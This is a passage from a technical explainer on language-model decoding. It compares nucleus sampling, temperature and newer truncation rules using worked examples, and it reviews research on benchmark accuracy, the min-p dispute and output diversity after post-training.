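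By this standard, nucleus sampling cuts too much when the distribution is peaked, and Hewitt and colleagues suspected that this could bring back repetition. They took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated each opening's last three tokens five more times, and had GPT-2 Large continue the text. With nucleus sampling, 47% of the continuations kept repeating. With their own rule, which keeps more tokens when the distribution is peaked, 26% did. The test was designed to provoke loops, so these rates are weak evidence of how often loops occur in ordinary use. A narrow nucleus can also help. When the prompt listed countries and their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct capital for the next country, while the looser rule also allowed wrong ones.

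Hewitt and colleagues call their mixture an idealization. They think its weakest assumption is that a model smooths less when many continuations are plausible. They also say they cannot tell which kinds of whole texts truncation rules out, and warn that truncation may stop models from discussing topics or names that are already rare.

### A guarantee for probability thresholds

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, replace the mixture with a condition on the model's errors. They assume that the model never underestimates any token's true probability by more than a fixed factor:

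P(v) ≥ e^(−δ) × P\*(v) for every token v, with the same δ.

They prove from this that the model cannot overestimate any token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). Probabilities sum to 1, so any excess on one token must come from the others. Each of the others can lose at most a fraction 1 − e^(−δ) of its true probability, and their true probabilities sum to at most 1, so together they can lose at most 1 − e^(−δ).

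A token that could never occur has a true probability of zero, so the model can give it a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ). If a program samples only tokens whose model probability is above that threshold, every token it picks has a true probability above zero.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on δ. If the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, the threshold is 5%. If it gives some tokens only half, the threshold rises to 50%, which allows at most one token per step. Even a 5% threshold would be too strict for the flat distribution in the last section, where 25 tokens had a probability of 4% each and none would pass. A single badly underestimated token is enough to break the condition, which must hold for the whole vocabulary. The proof also shows only that the tokens that pass have a nonzero true probability, which could be as low as one in a billion.

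Nucleus sampling fits the theorem only loosely because it has no fixed minimum probability. The guarantee applies only at steps where every token in the nucleus is above the threshold. Finlayson and colleagues describe rules with a moving threshold as guesses about where the model's errors are smaller. They also concede that it isn't entirely clear what a "true distribution" of language is, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

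"Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" links some of the errors in a model's probabilities to a design limit called the softmax bottleneck. GPT-2 XL summarizes the text so far as a list of 1,600 numbers, then scores each of about 50,000 tokens by comparing that list with one stored for the token. It can't adjust 50,000 probabilities independently with 1,600 numbers, so raising one token's probability also raises the probabilities of tokens with similar lists. If the true probabilities vary in more ways than the lists can express, more training can't remove all the errors.

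After "Taylor", for example, GPT-2 gives "Swift" a probability of 43%. It gives the fragment "Sw" 0.22%, more than the 0.17% it gives the plausible surname "Hanson", so no rule that cuts by probability alone can remove "Sw" and keep "Hanson". Finlayson and colleagues think this happens because the stored list for "Sw" resembles the one for "Swift". They built a rule that uses the stored lists to tell errors like "Sw" from plausible words like "Hanson". In small trials on GPT-2, text quality rose as the rule used more of the information in the lists. That supports the bottleneck as one cause of tail errors, but the rule was slow and didn't beat simpler rules at every model size.

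### Does the case still hold for newer models?

Today's chat models go through post-training, which teaches a text predictor to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Post-training also concentrates the model's probability on fewer tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that changing the decoding settings typically moves post-trained models' scores on science and technology exam questions by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for models without post-training.

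More peaked distributions leave less probability for the tail, but modern outputs can be much longer than GPT-2's 200 tokens. Suppose post-training cut the probability of sampling an unsuitable token from 1% to 0.01% per step. About 2% of 200-token answers would then contain at least one such token, compared with about 63% of 10,000-token answers.

The most direct recent test is *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026). La Rosa ran 13 post-trained open models on school maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions. On ten of the models, he compared sampling without a cut-off against nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 and three other cut-off rules. For the six models whose accuracy held up as the temperature rose, no rule reliably improved on sampling without a cut-off at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which are typical defaults. The largest gain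 in 96 comparisons was 3.3 percentage points, but each task had only 50 questions, so the results can't exclude a gain of up to 9 points.

The models still had a tail of unlikely tokens, and at a temperature of 1.3, which makes those tokens more likely, six of the 13 models lost between 17 and 38 points on the exam questions. Their scores fell because many outputs ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because the models gave more wrong answers. La Rosa had another AI model label a sample of outputs without telling it where they came from. It labelled every Llama-3.1 output that hit the limit at 1.3 as degenerate, and every one that did so at 0.7 as coherent but unfinished. Every cut-off rule improved accuracy on the four of these six models on which he tried them, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level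 at 0.7.

So these models still have tails of unlikely tokens that can ruin a text, but most of the models rarely sample from them at default temperatures. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its exam accuracy had already fallen by 8 points at a temperature of 1.0, and two of the newer cut-off rules raised it by about 11 points at that temperature. Hermes-3, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost only half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3. The harm done by the tail therefore depends on post-training as well as model size.

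*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) looked for tail errors by feeding models the reference answers to problems and recording how each model ranked the next token of the answer by probability. When the post-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its top token a probability above 80%, that token matched the reference 91% of the time and the second-ranked token only 4%. This method overstates the errors because a correct answer in different words counts as a mismatch.

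They also found that answers containing more tokens with a probability below 10% were less often right. Difficult questions may explain part of that, because they both produce uncertain distributions and lead to mistakes. A comparison of sampling methods on the same questions avoids this problem. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each school maths problem at temperature 1 and took the most common one:

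| Model | Full sampling | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.3% | 79.5% |

The gain almost disappeared in the largest of the three models, which has 3 billion parameters. But the gain may also depend on how hard the problems are, because harder problems need longer answers. Li and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out long chains of intermediate steps, on problems from two years of a mathematics competition. Removing every token with a probability below 5% raised the share of correct answers from 48.7% to 54.9% on the 2024 problems and left it at 56.1% on the 2025 problems. The test used a fixed threshold rather than nucleus sampling, so it shows only that removing unlikely tokens can still help a newer model on some problems.

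All of these tasks have a single correct answer, while Holtzman and colleagues studied open-ended writing. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares full and nucleus sampling on a post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, but it measures how varied the answers are, not how good. The argument for removing unlikely tokens when current models write open-ended text therefore still relies largely on results from GPT-2 and on theory.

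## How do temperature and the threshold p work together, and what are the alternatives?

Most programs that offer a threshold p also offer a temperature, T, and the nucleus depends on both. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v; T) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives an equivalent definition of temperature in terms of probabilities, in which each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 therefore changes nothing. If one token is 100 times as likely as another, it becomes only 10 times as likely at T = 2, which takes the square root of the ratio, and 10,000 times as likely at T = 0.5, which squares it.

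As T approaches 0, these ratios grow without limit and all the probability moves to the top token, so sampling approaches greedy decoding. The formula can't divide by zero, so programs that accept T = 0 treat it as greedy decoding. As T grows, the ratios approach 1 and the distribution approaches an even spread over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context.

Temperature changes the odds between tokens without changing their ranking. It never removes a token, because a positive probability raised to any power stays positive. The threshold p does remove tokens, but it leaves the odds among the remaining ones unchanged.

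### One distribution at three temperatures

Suppose that a model gives five tokens, A to E, probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, and that p is 0.9.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.730 | 0.500 | 0.349 |
| B | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.247 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.198 |
| D | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.121 |
| E | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.086 |
| Nucleus at p = 0.9 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

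The threshold stays at 0.9, but the nucleus grows from two tokens to four as the temperature rises. A low temperature and a threshold reinforce each other. At T = 0.5, the nucleus excludes C, which had a 16% chance under the model's own distribution.

The total variation distance between P and Q is guaranteed to be at most 1 − p, which is 0.1 here, only at T = 1. At T = 0.5, A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.2 after rescaling, so the distance from P is 0.30. At T = 2, the distance is 0.15. Even if p is close to 1, we therefore can't tell much about how far Q is from P without also knowing the temperature.

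### Which comes first

The table is for a program that applies temperature before making the cut. A program that cuts first keeps A, B and C whatever the temperature, then reweights them. At T = 2, D has a probability of about 13% after rescaling if temperature comes first, and zero if the cut comes first. At T = 0.5, applying temperature first removes C, which would have a probability of about 8% if the cut came first. At T = 1, both orders give the same probabilities.

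Common programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after the top-p cut. According to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, makes the top-p cut first. Two testers can therefore report the same T and p but have sampled from different distributions.

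The order of temperature and truncation seems to have little effect on accuracy at moderate temperatures. La Rosa tested nucleus sampling and one other rule in both orders on school maths and exam questions. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Some of that change must be chance, because the order has no effect at 1.0.

### Why a fixed share lets in the tail

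The five-token example has no real tail. Suppose instead that a single token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally.

| Temperature | Tail's share of the probability | Tokens in the nucleus at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1 |
| 1.3 | 29% | about 66,000 |
| 1.5 | 68% | about 85,000 |
| 2.0 | 97% | about 90,000 |

At T = 1, the top token is about ten million times as likely as any one tail token. At T = 2, it is only about 3,000 times as likely, so the 100,000 tail tokens together are more likely than it is. Nucleus sampling must keep tokens that hold at least 90% of the probability, so it has to include some tail tokens once the tail holds more than 10%. At T = 1.3, the program would still draw a tail token 22% of the time, compared with 29% without nucleus sampling.

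In real models, the tail of the distribution slopes downwards, so the change is less sudden, but the token counts follow a similar pattern. Roush and colleagues logged the tokens that each sampling rule kept while ten models wrote long texts. At p = 0.9, the median nucleus had 2 tokens at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. At one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, the nucleus grew from 4 tokens to 51,845.

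### Five other rules for making the cut

Several newer rules keep or drop each token based on the shape of the distribution. All the rules in the table below act after temperature, and H is the entropy in natural-log units. The third column shows how many tokens each rule keeps in the five-token example. The last column gives the medians that Roush and colleagues recorded for the rules they tested.

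| Rule and setting | Which tokens it keeps | Kept in the example at T = 0.5, 1, 2 | Median kept at T = 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | The most likely, until they hold a share p | 2, 3, 4 | 2, about 90,000 |
| Locally typical, share 0.9 | Those with −log P(v) closest to H, until they hold the chosen share | 2, 3, 4 | – |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | P(v) > min(ε, α × exp(−H)) | 5, 5, 5 | – |
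| Min-p, b = 0.1 | P(v) ≥ b × the top token's probability | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | Logit within n standard deviations of the highest | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| p-less | P(v) ≥ Σ P(u)² | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 21 |

**Locally typical sampling** prefers tokens whose surprisal (−log P) is close to the entropy H, the average surprisal of the next token under the model's distribution. It can exclude tokens that are too predictable as well as ones that are too surprising, as *Advancing Decoding Strategies* (2025) explains. It adds tokens in order of their closeness to H until their total probability reaches a set share, though the version in that paper instead keeps every token within a fixed distance of H. In the example at T = 1, H is 1.26 and B is closest to it, with a −log P of 1.39. If the share were 0.2, the rule would keep B and drop A, the most likely token.

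With a share of 0.9, this rule is as vulnerable to high temperatures as nucleus sampling, and it can do worse. In the example with 100,000 tail tokens, the typical token at T = 2 is a tail token, so the rule would take its entire 90% from the tail and exclude the one suitable token.

**Eta sampling** is the rule with which Hewitt and colleagues reduced looping in their test with Wikipedia biographies. It removes tokens whose probability is below a cut-off, which is the smaller of ε, a fixed value of around 0.0009, and α × exp(−H). Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and exp(−H) is the probability each token would have in an even distribution with the same entropy, H. The cut-off therefore falls when the model is uncertain. All five tokens in the example are far above ε, so eta sampling keeps them all. Its weakness is that the cut-off also falls when a high temperature flattens the distribution.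 In the example with the long tail, raising T to 2 raises the entropy so much that, for any α below about 0.78, the cut-off is lower than the tail tokens' probabilities and the rule removes nothing.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced **min-p**, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. This fraction, written b here to distinguish it from the threshold p, is usually 0.05 to 0.1. In the example, at b = 0.1 and T = 1, the cut-off is 0.05, so min-p keeps D and removes E. At T = 2, the cut-off falls to 0.035, and min-p keeps both.

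When min-p is applied after temperature, it keeps a token if the token's original probability is at least bᵀ times that of the top token. At b = 0.1, the token needs a tenth of the top token's probability at T = 1, a hundredth at T = 2 and a thousandth at T = 3. Min-p therefore keeps more tokens as temperature rises, but it excludes a token ten million times less likely than the top one until T reaches about 7.

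Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about how rainbows form, which stops just before the word for what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. Raising the temperature to T = 3 lowers the model's probability for "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. At that temperature, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 raises it only to 38.2%, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and raises "light" to 80.9%.

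**Top-nσ** keeps the tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest logit. *Top-nσ* (2024) proves that temperature can't change which tokens the rule keeps, because dividing all logits by T divides both their distance from the highest and their standard deviation by T. Top-k has the same property, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. In the example, the standard deviation is about 1.0. B's logit is 0.69 below A's and C's is 1.14 below, so with n = 1 the rule keeps A and B at all three temperatures.

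**p-less sampling** (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) has no setting to tune. It keeps each token whose probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues treat one draw as the model's choice and the other as the right answer, assuming the model's probabilities are correct. The cut-off is then the chance that a token drawn at random from the distribution is right. The top token always passes because the cut-off is an average of the probabilities, weighted by themselves, and an average can't exceed the largest value.

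In the example at T = 1, the p-less cut-off is 0.343 and only A passes, so sampling is greedy at that step. At T = 2, the cut-off falls to 0.244 and B, with 0.247, also passes. The published rule computes the cut-off after temperature, so the tokens it keeps can change with temperature. Roush and colleagues saw the median number kept rise from 1 to 21. La Rosa describes p-less as keeping the same tokens at every temperature, which isn't right for the published rule.

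### The dispute over min-p

Min-p is the most contested of these rules. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that it improves the quality and variety of text, especially at high temperatures, and their paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR in 2025. Their main benchmark results come from Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options each) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table gives accuracy in percent, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.

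| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Min-p's 26.3% on GPQA at T = 2 is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it shows little more than that the model could still name an option. The maths problems are a better test. Min-p lost about half its accuracy on them between T = 0.7 and T = 1.5, while nucleus sampling lost nearly all of it. But both rules did best at T = 0.7, where they were about equal.

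Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B. After excluding 16 people who failed attention checks, they had 54 readers. Each reader scored sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and for variety, with sets generated at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. They reported that min-p consistently scored higher than nucleus sampling.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without any cut. Its significance test had also pooled all the settings, including one where nucleus sampling ran at p = 0.1, which made the stories from nucleus sampling nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the settings meant to give more variety, comparing min-p with nucleus sampling and with no cut. Five were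 significant at the 5% level. After a correction for running 12 tests, no comparison with nucleus sampling was significant, and min-p was significantly better only in quality, against sampling without a cut at T = 3.

That doesn't show the rules are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, though often by only about a tenth of a point. The bigger problem with both analyses is that all the readers rated the same three stories for each setting. One unusually good story could have raised a rule's score, and no test across readers can detect that. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the variety scores describe only those three stories. It's also odd that stories sampled without a cut at T = 3 got 6.83 for quality, since uncut text at such temperatures is usually gibberish.

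Schaeffer and colleagues then reran the maths test on a much larger scale, with base and post-trained versions of models from four families, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six settings each for top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p. They compared the best scores for each rule after trying the same number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others on 2 of 12 models.

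Comparing each rule's best score is a different test from the one in the original paper. The best score usually comes from a low temperature, where the rules behave alike, so it provides little evidence about which rule works best at T = 2. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at fixed temperatures by arguing that users often pick a temperature first. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures, but point out that every rule produces worse output there. Someone who only wants accurate answers can lower the temperature instead.

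The min-p paper changed in response to comments from Schaeffer and Kazdan. The revised version includes the missing scores and omits the claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. It also corrects a comparison judged by an AI model. The first version had reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0%) but the lower of two for nucleus sampling (50.1% instead of 50.4%).

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a second human study, with full-length stories, more reasonable settings for nucleus sampling, and temperature applied before the cut instead of after. They say it reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, because min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did in others. They also found an average of 5.80 misprinted as 7.80.

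Schaeffer (2025) writes in a blog post that the re-analysis began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the methods were roughly the same, and that he could make any of them look best by choosing which results to present.

### Tests above a temperature of 1

Later experiments support the narrower claim that nucleus sampling performs badly at high temperatures and that some other rules perform better. Tan and colleagues tested p-less sampling on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, and averaged accuracy over that range for four sets of maths, science and reasoning questions. On school maths with Mistral-7B, p-less scored 0.562, min-p 0.523 and nucleus sampling 0.438. With the much larger Llama-3-70B, the scores were closer, at 0.932, 0.924 and 0.870 in the same order.

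An average over that range favours rules that still work at temperatures few people use for maths. Tan and colleagues list the creative writing results by temperature, which makes them more informative. For each of 100 prompts, an AI judge compared a story generated with each rule to one from full sampling. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each rule won, adjusted for story length.

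| Model | Temperature | Nucleus | Min-p | p-less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 4.4 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 54.1 | 60.3 |

At T = 1, nucleus sampling was ahead of p-less on one model and behind on the other. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so both differences could easily be due to chance. The drop at T = 1.5 is far too large for that.

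The drawback of p-less's stability is that raising the temperature does little to vary its output. On one set of science questions, its score for variety of wording was 0.63 at T = 0.5 and 0.64 at T = 2. Nucleus sampling's score rose from 0.63 to 1.00, the score of text that hardly ever repeats a phrase, because by T = 2 it was producing noise. Tan and colleagues report that p-less output becomes more varied at temperatures above 2.

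Roush and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 29 open models with 1 to 122 billion parameters. Three of the researchers, Roush, Nguyen and Shwartz-Ziv, had also worked on min-p, and Thoughtworks, the company where Tan and colleagues developed p-less, funded them. Top-nσ, which neither the min-p group nor the p-less group invented, did best in their tests.

In one of their tests, Qwen3.5-9B worked as a coding agent, running commands and editing files to fix 50 real software bugs. A fix counted if the repaired program passed its own tests, so no judge was involved. At T = 1.5, the agent fixed none of the bugs with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, 48% with min-p, 52% with top-nσ and 58% with p-less. This kind of work is unusually sensitive to tokens sampled from the tail because a single garbled command can end an attempt.

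They also tested the explanation by choosing the kept tokens at T = 1 and applying the higher temperature only afterwards. Min-p and p-less kept their quality up to T = 3, with ratings of 4.1 to 4.6 out of 10, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 when the temperature was applied first. The change would not have helped if the problem were flatter odds among good tokens. Nucleus sampling recovered only partly, because at uncertain steps it keeps many low-ranked tokens even at T = 1, and a high temperature then makes them more likely. Its median set at T = 1 is small, but the mean was 73 tokens.

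### At ordinary temperatures

At temperatures of 1 and below, the choice of rule has much less effect on quality. When Roush and colleagues ran the same coding agent at T = 1, it fixed 46% of the bugs with nucleus sampling, with min-p and with no cut. Top-nσ reached 52% and p-less 48%, but no difference from nucleus sampling was statistically significant. On a set of 175 programming problems, every rule solved between 61% and 64% at temperatures up to 1. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 fell to 51% at T = 1.3, while min-p, top-nσ and p-less stayed at 63%.

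This agrees with La Rosa's finding that no rule reliably beat sampling without a cut on models that held their accuracy. La Rosa also cites results from the developers of Min-k, another rule from 2026, in which top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p scored within one point of each other on school maths at T = 1. Developers of new rules usually present evidence that their rules are better, so a tie reported by them is fairly convincing.

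There is at least one exception. On questions that followed up to 120,000 tokens of text, models answered 39.5% correctly with top-nσ at T = 1 and 36.6% with nucleus sampling. When only one method led to the right answer, it was top-nσ 355 times and nucleus sampling 269 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

So the comparisons give little reason to think that nucleus sampling harms ordinary output at a temperature of 1 or below, or that replacing it would help much. But they measure average quality, and sampling rules with the same average quality can give rare outputs very different probabilities. In the five-token example at T = 1, token D has a 6% chance under full sampling and about the same under min-p at b = 0.1, but it can never appear under nucleus sampling at p = 0.9.

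## How much do these settings change the variety of outputs?

Lowering p or the temperature makes a model's outputs more alike. Raising them varies the wording, but post-trained models often still give the same few answers in different words. Researchers therefore need separate measures for variety of wording, variety of meaning, and how much a test score changes when the test is repeated.

### Three kinds of variability

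The distinct n-gram score, which Wiher and colleagues list, is a simple measure of variety in wording. It divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of such sequences. For example, "The dog has a ball" and "The dog has a bone" each contain four two-word sequences. Three sequences appear in both texts, so there are five different sequences out of eight, and the score is 0.625. The score tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, so it can mislead when a setting also changes length. Self-BLEU, which Holtzman and colleagues used on GPT-2, also measures wording.

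**Meaning.** Two texts can give the same answer in mostly different words, or opposite answers while differing by only one word. One way to measure variety of meaning is to group outputs with the same meaning and count the groups. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) put two outputs in the same group if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix, so the group counts are approximate. A change of decision, such as refusing instead of complying, also counts as a difference in meaning.

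Comparing texts with an embedding model takes fewer resources. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

The usual measure of how much scores vary is their standard deviation across runs. Calculating it for r runs means squaring each score's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing by r − 1 and taking the square root. Scores of 70, 72 and 74 have a standard deviation of 2. This measure can miss changes in wording, because a model can reword every answer between runs and still get the same score.

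### From one step to a whole answer

The five-token example from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, shows how the settings reduce entropy. The last column assumes ten steps in a row with this distribution.

| Settings | Entropy in bits | Effective choices per step | Effective number of ten-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cut | 1.82 | 3.5 | about 300,000 |
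| T = 1, p = 0.9 | 1.43 | 2.7 | about 20,000 |
| T = 0.5, no cut | 1.15 | 2.2 | about 2,900 |
| T = 1, p = 0.7 | 0.92 | 1.9 | about 580 |
| T = 0.5, p = 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering p or T never raises the entropy at a single step, because it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Over a whole text, a lower setting can occasionally lead to wording that has more plausible continuations, but it nearly always reduces entropy overall.

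A token choice affects variety more when the rest of the answer depends on it. Suppose an answer starts with "Yes" with probability 0.92 or "No" with probability 0.08, and the rest of the answer defends whichever word came first. Full sampling produces a "No" answer in 8% of runs, and sampling at T = 0.5 produces one in 0.75%. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 excludes "No" as the first word, so every answer defends "Yes."

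In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the first two tokens matter. For those two tokens, they let a model choose only among options that a judge model had found to lead to acceptable outputs. The model then continued normally. For comparison, they tuned the usual sampling rules to give the most variety while keeping at least 80% of outputs acceptable. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, averaged 0.40 with this filter, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with both nucleus sampling and no cut. The spread around each average was 0.11 to 0.15, so the order of the usual rules is uncertain. But the experiment does show that the model had other usable openings, which led to noticeably different outputs.

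### How alike are the outputs of post-trained models?

Zhang and colleagues drew ten outputs per prompt from each of 20 models at T = 1, using 1,100 prompts that invite different answers. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers per prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Small models varied more, with Llama-3.2-1B giving 6.74 compared with 3.20 for Llama-3.1-405B. But the small model's extra answers were often poor, and it scored lower on a measure that combines novelty with quality.

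Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. They all worked or studied at the same institution, yet their answers were more varied than those of most models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that Zhang and colleagues print. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025.

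Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with nucleus sampling in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, at T = 1 and p = 0.9. They focus on 25 of those models. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among a model's 50 responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Sometimes two models wrote exactly the same motto or slogan.

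It's hard to tell how much repetition a similarity of 0.8 implies. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be closer than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison, using responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. They selected pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. They estimated that ordinary pairs of responses to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often. This suggests that answering the same request in the same style accounts for some of the measured similarity,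 but not all of it.

They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly at the same settings. An AI model labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, and the next most common image in 18.4% (some responses offered several). The models clearly favor the river, but it is also an old and popular human metaphor. Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, so we don't know whether the models favor it more than people do.

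Comparing copies of one model from different stages of training gives better evidence about the cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, all at T = 0.6 and p = 0.95. Diversity of meaning, computed as 1 minus the average cosine similarity, fell from 0.32 before post-training to 0.12 in the finished version that reasons before answering and 0.11 in the version that answers directly.

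The reasoning version's stories became more similar in meaning during post-training, but more varied in wording. Its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An AI judge also preferred the post-trained version's stories to the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Losing them accounted for more than 90% of the reduction on one set of programming problems. On a test of following instructions, however, 83% of the reduction remained when Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs. Model versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating example answers or learning from preferences between answers, kept 93% of the original diversity on average but were much less accurate.

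### Does a higher temperature help?

Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with min-p at b = 0.1 and T = 2, and report that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure of 79%, which refers to averages over 50 responses, but the responses were clearly still alike. At these settings, min-p removes every token whose original probability is less than a hundredth of the top token's, so rarer openings could not appear.

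*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested this more directly by having Qwen3-8B play games at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of the original model's play by 0.73, and raising it to 1.3 added another 0.48. Further training on example games narrowed the model's play, and raising the temperature was not enough to restore the variety.

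*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports a similar result for two models trained to answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in place of real respondents. Training them on preferences between answers had narrowed the spread of opinion across the simulated population. One measure of that spread was 0.50 for the more affected model, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the measure by at most 0.03 in either model. The experiment didn't include temperatures above 1 or nucleus sampling.

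Higher temperatures can reduce variety of meaning. In conversations between several models, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that discussions generally moved furthest from where they started at intermediate temperatures, and less far with greedy decoding or at the highest temperature. One possible reason is that a conversation has to stay coherent to develop an idea.

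### Why the settings can't restore a lost answer

Temperature and p can only adjust the probabilities the model already assigns. In the last section's example, one token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest. Suppose that training has also left a second good answer with a probability of one in a million. At T = 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes that answer. Raising p to 1 only restores its original probability. Also raising the temperature to 2 increases its probability to about one in 33,000, but 97% of draws are then unsuitable tokens.

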